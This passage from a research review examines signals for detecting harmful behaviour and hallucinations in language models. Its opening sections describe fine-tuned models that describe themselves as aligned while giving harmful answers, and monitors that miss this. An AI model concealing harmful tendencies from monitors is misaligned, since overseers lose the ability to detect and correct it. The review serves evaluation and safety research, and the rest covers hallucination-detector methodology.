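Kaplan applied the seven trait directions to two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, after fine-tuning them on medical advice that contained different shares of harmful answers. He also asked 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would decline resources or powers that it didn't need. The table shows the change in the share of aligned answers, in percentage points, compared with training on correct advice alone:

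| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

In both models, the internal readings changed steadily with the share of harmful training data. They matched the behaviour of Llama, which has no separate reasoning phase, and of Qwen with reasoning off. With reasoning on, Qwen's answers hardly changed until 90% of the training data was harmful.

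Repeated sampling with reasoning on would have missed the change, because at a harmful share of 75%, about 95% of Qwen's answers were still aligned, similar to the result after training on correct advice. The internal reading revealed a tendency that appeared once Kaplan switched reasoning off. But he took all the readings with reasoning off, so they can't show where the hidden states were while the model reasoned before giving an acceptable answer. Lu and colleagues also tested only models without reasoning, so their correlations may not apply to models that reason before they reply.

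A monitor can also miss harmful behaviour if it tracks the wrong direction. Three of Weckauff and colleagues' six fine-tuned versions always identified themselves as aligned, yet gave harmful answers to 65–97% of questions in at least one of ten runs. A monitor that tracked only self-description would have passed all three. In a preliminary analysis, the direction for harmful behaviour was almost at right angles to the one for how the model described itself.

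### Which predictor has better support

The direction in which a model's character drifts is better supported as a predictor of harmful behaviour than instability is. Position along the Assistant Axis correlates moderately with harmful replies, trait directions separate harmful from harmless fine-tuning, and changing the hidden states along such directions changes behaviour. There is no comparable evidence for instability, because error incoherence describes failures that researchers have already identified.

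No published study appears to have scored the same replies by both position and disagreement between runs, so instability could still be useful. Direction also has an advantage in these experiments because the researchers knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. A developer who doesn't know which trait has changed may have no direction to monitor, but repeated runs could still produce an unexpected harmful answer that a single run would miss.

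## How much instability measures add to simpler signals

Before measuring any instability, a developer who wants to flag doubtful answers can already use the question, the answer's length and wording, and often the token probabilities. An instability measure with a high AUROC may only duplicate this information. If token probability and between-run disagreement each have an AUROC of 0.75 and carry the same information, a detector that uses both will still score 0.75. If their mistakes are unrelated and their scores follow bell curves, it will score about 0.83. The separate AUROCs are the same in both cases, so researchers have to combine the signals and measure the gain.

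### Answer length and faulty labels

Length distorts results in short question answering as well as in long reasoning, partly because of how researchers decide which answers are wrong. Many use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that an answer and a reference share in the same order. They often count an answer as a hallucination if its F1 is below 0.3. If the reference is "Hartford" and the model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", one of the answer's six words matches, and so does the reference's only word. The F1 is

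2 × (1/6 × 1) / (1/6 + 1) = 0.29,

so this correct answer counts as a hallucination. The wrong date "1 October 1988" scores 0.67 against "1 October 1998" and passes.

Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, had people grade 200 answers from a Mistral model, including many on which ROUGE and a language-model judge disagreed. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74% for the judge. The researchers then scored several detectors against both kinds of label. These AUROCs are averages over three question sets:

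| Detector | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Token probabilities (perplexity) | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |

EigenScore does better than semantic entropy with ROUGE labels but worse with the judge's labels. Switching from ROUGE to the judge caused the largest fall for token probabilities with Mistral on Google-search questions, from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues report this as a 45.9% drop because they divide by the lower figure, but relative to the starting score it is 31%.

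Labelling mistakes don't always favour one detector over another. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove that mistakes unrelated to a detector's score only add noise and pull the AUROC towards 0.5. If the mistakes and the score both depend on another factor, such as response length, the AUROC is systematically wrong.

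For example, suppose that a model gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and half of each group are long. A detector that flags long answers has an AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose that the grader marks all 30 long right answers as wrong. The "wrong" group then has 50 long answers and 20 short ones, while the "right" group has 30 short ones. The same useless detector now scores

(50 + ½ × 20) / 70 = 0.86.

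Length can still predict real errors. With labels from the judge and a few worked examples in the prompt, Janiak and colleagues compared semantic entropy with three measures of length:

| Measure | Runs needed | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Length of one answer | 1 | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length | 10 | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length between runs | 10 | 0.751 | 0.610 |

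They conclude that simple measures of length can rival complex detectors. The measures in the last two rows do, but they need as many runs as semantic entropy, and variation in length is itself a form of disagreement between runs. The length of one answer, which requires no extra computation, scores 0.10 below semantic entropy with Llama and 0.04 below it with Mistral. In Santilli and colleagues' experiments, length ranked last once a language model did the grading, so its value seems to depend heavily on the models and prompts.

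The effect of controlling for length varies just as widely. Doing so lowered the AUROC of Dahlem and colleagues' attention measures by up to 0.28, and the better measures then scored 0.62 to 0.84. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), comparing only answers of similar length lowered a detector's AUROC from 0.894 to 0.881. That detector uses the hidden states of a second model, so it can succeed without measuring internal instability in the model that wrote the answer.

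### What the question alone reveals

If a model is good at science and bad at history, a detector can predict many of its errors by recognising history questions. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how well the question alone predicts errors. They gave each question to a separate text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which can recognise topics but probably stores few facts. From the encoder's output, a classifier predicted whether an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model would answer correctly. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six question sets, although it had no access to the Llama model's hidden states or probabilities.

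They then regrouped the questions so that the test covered subjects absent from training. These are the AUROCs on ParaRel, a set of factual questions:

| Predictor | Same subjects | New subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder that sees only the question | 0.826 | 0.576 |
| Probe on Llama's hidden state | 0.888 | 0.703 |
| Llama's first-token probabilities, one-word answers | 0.692 | 0.731 |

The probe looks far better than token probabilities on familiar subjects, but token probabilities do slightly better on new ones, as long as the model has to answer in one word. The probe still beats the encoder on new subjects, so it does detect something about the model. Seo and colleagues estimate how much this contributes by subtracting the encoder's AUROC from the probe's, which gives 0.06 on familiar subjects and 0.13 on new ones. The estimate is rough because the AUROCs of overlapping signals can't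 simply be added or subtracted.

On some datasets, the question alone doesn't help predict whether a model will hallucinate. *FactCheckmate* (2024) reports that a classifier given only the questions was right about half the time, no better than guessing, while one given the model's hidden states was right more than 70% of the time. Because results differ between datasets, researchers need to run the question-only test on their own data.

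### Cues that don't transfer

The wording of a dataset's answers can also reveal which ones are false. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, compared 22 detection methods on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, including their own probe, which uses the differences, angles and distances between hidden states at four layers. The probe scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own. A method that compared the wording of false and reference answers, without using hidden states, scored 0.98 on the ready-made ones.

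They also trained a similar probe on the hidden states alone, without the differences between layers, to test whether those differences matter. Averaged over 12 models, this simpler probe scored 0.72 on TruthfulQA, while the original scored 0.67. Both scored 0.88 on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields. A linear probe can subtract one state from another by itself, so the test mainly shows that adding the angle and distance explicitly brought no consistent benefit.

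One of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's between-run measures, a classifier trained on how much the hidden states vary over ten samples, did better than their summary suggests. Their summary puts every method between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, a set of answers based on supplied documents, but the detailed results give this measure 0.78. On TruthfulQA it scored 0.27, which they attribute to myths that the model repeats with little variation. But a classifier trained on labelled examples from the same set should have learned to treat low variation as a warning, so a mistake in the code or labels is at least as likely. Until someone resolves these inconsistencies, neither figure is good evidence about instability.

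When a detector is tested on a different dataset, cues specific to its training dataset no longer help it. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others, using four Mistral and Llama models. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level. But they rarely beat a baseline that used only the lowest token score in the answer, even though the scoring rule favoured the probes by counting an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7. The probes transferred best between tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts.

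A baseline that uses token probabilities can be stronger if it includes only the tokens that determine whether the answer is right, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. With one Mistral model, this restriction raised the baseline's AUROC on trivia questions from 0.63 to 0.75. Researchers who compare a new detector with the weaker version may credit the detector with a gain that plain token probabilities could have provided.

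### Adding hidden states to a strong baseline

Li, Ma and Wang measured the added value of hidden states directly. They first built a detector from five blocks of information available without hidden states:

- the identity of the answer, such as the option chosen
- its surface form, including length
- its text
- token probabilities, agreement between samples and, in one task, the model's stated confidence
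- the prompt.

A separate logistic regression turned each of the five blocks into a score, and another combined the scores. The researchers then added a sixth score, based on a hidden state about 70% of the way through the model's layers, and measured the change in AUROC on the same test data.

The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two cybersecurity tasks. In the first, open recall, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and gives its catalogue identifier. The second is multiple choice.

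| Model and task | Five blocks | Hidden state alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

The abstract gives gains of about 0.004 and 0.039. The first is Llama's result on recall, which Qwen matched only after the researchers rewrote each identifier as a separate statement. The second is Llama's result on multiple choice with a stronger baseline. The original baseline included Llama's answer but not its explanation. Adding the explanation raised the baseline from 0.747 to 0.769 and cut the gain from hidden states from 0.060 to 0.039.

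On recall, the identifier-only baseline had an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. This is less impressive than it sounds, because an answer counted as wrong only if it contained an identifier that didn't exist, so a real identifier for the wrong weakness passed. The same identifiers also appeared in both the training and test data, so the detector could have memorized which ones were fake. In a variant that divided the identifiers into five groups and tested on one group at a time, the baseline fell to 0.809 and the gain from hidden states rose to 0.029, although this variant also changed which errors counted.

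The gains on recall are small partly because there was little room for improvement. With a baseline of 0.989, even a perfect detector could add only 0.011. In all four rows, hidden states closed 14% to 24% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

The result also depends on the fourth block. Without it, Qwen's baseline on multiple choice fell from 0.820 to 0.568, and hidden states appeared to add 0.257 instead of 0.029. Llama's baseline fell from 0.747 to 0.560, and the apparent gain from hidden states rose to 0.222. A study that compared hidden states only with text and length would overstate their value several times over for a developer who also has probabilities and repeated samples.

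This is good evidence that the fourth block matters on multiple choice. On recall, removing it lowered both models' baselines by only about 0.004. But the block combines token probabilities with between-run disagreement, and Li and colleagues didn't test them separately, so disagreement could account for most of the block's value or almost none. The experiment shows how much hidden states add to a baseline that already includes one kind of instability, but not how much instability adds to token probabilities.

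This experiment also didn't test trajectories. The detector received one vector per answer, either the hidden state at the chosen option or an average over the identifier's tokens, so it couldn't use changes from token to token or from layer to layer. Chen and colleagues' comparison tests change within a run more directly, and it found that divergence added almost nothing beyond peak entropy. Neither experiment used models close to the size of today's leading ones.

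### When errors are rare

Even a real gain in AUROC may make little difference when most answers are right. Four of the six datasets that Hussain and Kantarcioglu used have equal numbers of true and false answers, but in Li and colleagues' experiments, where errors arose naturally, between 4% and 19% of answers were wrong.

Suppose that 5% of 10,000 answers are wrong, and that a detector catches 60% of the wrong answers and flags 25% of the right ones. It correctly flags 300 of the 500 wrong answers and falsely flags 2,375 of the 9,500 right ones. Only

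300 / (300 + 2,375) = 11%

of its warnings are right. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of about 0.74, similar to many of the instability measures in the literature. With the same detector, the share of correct warnings changes with the error rate:

| Answers that are wrong | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 71% |
| 20% | 38% |
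| 5% | 11% |
| 1% | 2% |

The probe in *Grounding Probes* had an F1 of 0.76 overall but 0.40 on answers from two models that hallucinated about 10% of the time.

A detector whose warnings are right 11% of the time can still save work, because a person would find one error in every nine flagged answers, compared with one in every 20 answers picked at random. But the detector would be poorly suited to blocking answers automatically, since it would block about eight right answers for every wrong one.

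When errors are rare, reducing false alarms helps more than catching additional errors. Raising the share of wrong answers caught from 60% to 80% would make 14% of warnings correct, while cutting the share of correct answers flagged from 25% to 10% would make 24% of warnings correct. An instability measure would therefore be most useful if it could clear correct answers that simpler measures flag, for instance because they are long or use unusual words.

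### A test that would isolate instability

A decisive test would have to control for all these problems at once. Researchers would ask a current large model ordinary questions and keep its errors at their natural rate. People would grade some of the answers, and a judge from a different model family would grade the rest, to reduce the chance that the judge and the detector share biases.

The researchers would then build the detector in stages and record the gain at each one:

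| Stage | Information added |
|---|---|
| 1 | topic and type of question, length and wording of the answer |
| 2 | probabilities of the tokens that decide the answer, and the model's stated confidence |
| 3 | between-run disagreement |
| 4 | changes in token probabilities and hidden states within a run |

The order matters because stages 1 and 2 need only one run and little compute. Stage 4 would also need a control with the steps shuffled, like the one Chen and colleagues ran.

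Matching answers by length and topic would guard against anything stage 1 missed. For within-run measures, the best comparison is between a right and a wrong run of the same question, as in Mallappa's experiment. That doesn't work for between-run disagreement, which gives every run of a question the same score, so researchers would have to compare different questions on the same topic with answers of similar length.

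A study that separates stable errors from variable ones would need two sets of samples per question, one to measure disagreement and one to classify the error. If it used the same samples for both, disagreement would miss the stable errors by definition. Orgad and colleagues offer a possible classification based on 30 samples. They call a model consistently incorrect on a question if it gives the same wrong answer at least half the time, and they put questions with more than ten different answers in a separate group. Their probes identified the second group well, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but the first only modestly, at 0.59 to 0.67.

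*The Detectability Gap* (2026) tests diffusion language models, which fill in an answer over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. It reports results separately for "Ghost" errors, which persist across runs, and "Flickering" errors, which vary. The detector uses only one run, and its inputs include when each answer token becomes fixed and how confident the model is beforehand. It detected Ghost errors with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.79. Flickering errors were easier to detect in all six combinations of model and question set, though the difference was statistically significant in only four. The way an answer develops within one run can therefore contain some information about persistent errors, at least in this kind of model.

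The detector would also have to work on tasks it was not trained on, with its alarm threshold set in advance. Otherwise, a gain could come from the topic and dataset cues that inflated earlier results.

Such a test would need many questions. Li and colleagues could measure Qwen's gain to within about 0.01 with 318 errors among 1,750 multiple-choice questions. At an error rate of 5%, researchers would need about 6,400 questions to collect as many errors. If only a quarter of those errors were stable, the margin of error for the stable ones would be about twice as wide, too wide to detect a gain of 0.01.

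The comparison should also account for cost, because measuring disagreement between runs may require ten extra runs, and a developer could spend the same money on having a second model check the answer. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that a second model would help most with errors that stay the same across runs, which disagreement misses. Outside researchers could compare these two options on most commercial models, because both need only the finished answers. Testing hidden states in the leading closed models would require access that only their developers can give.
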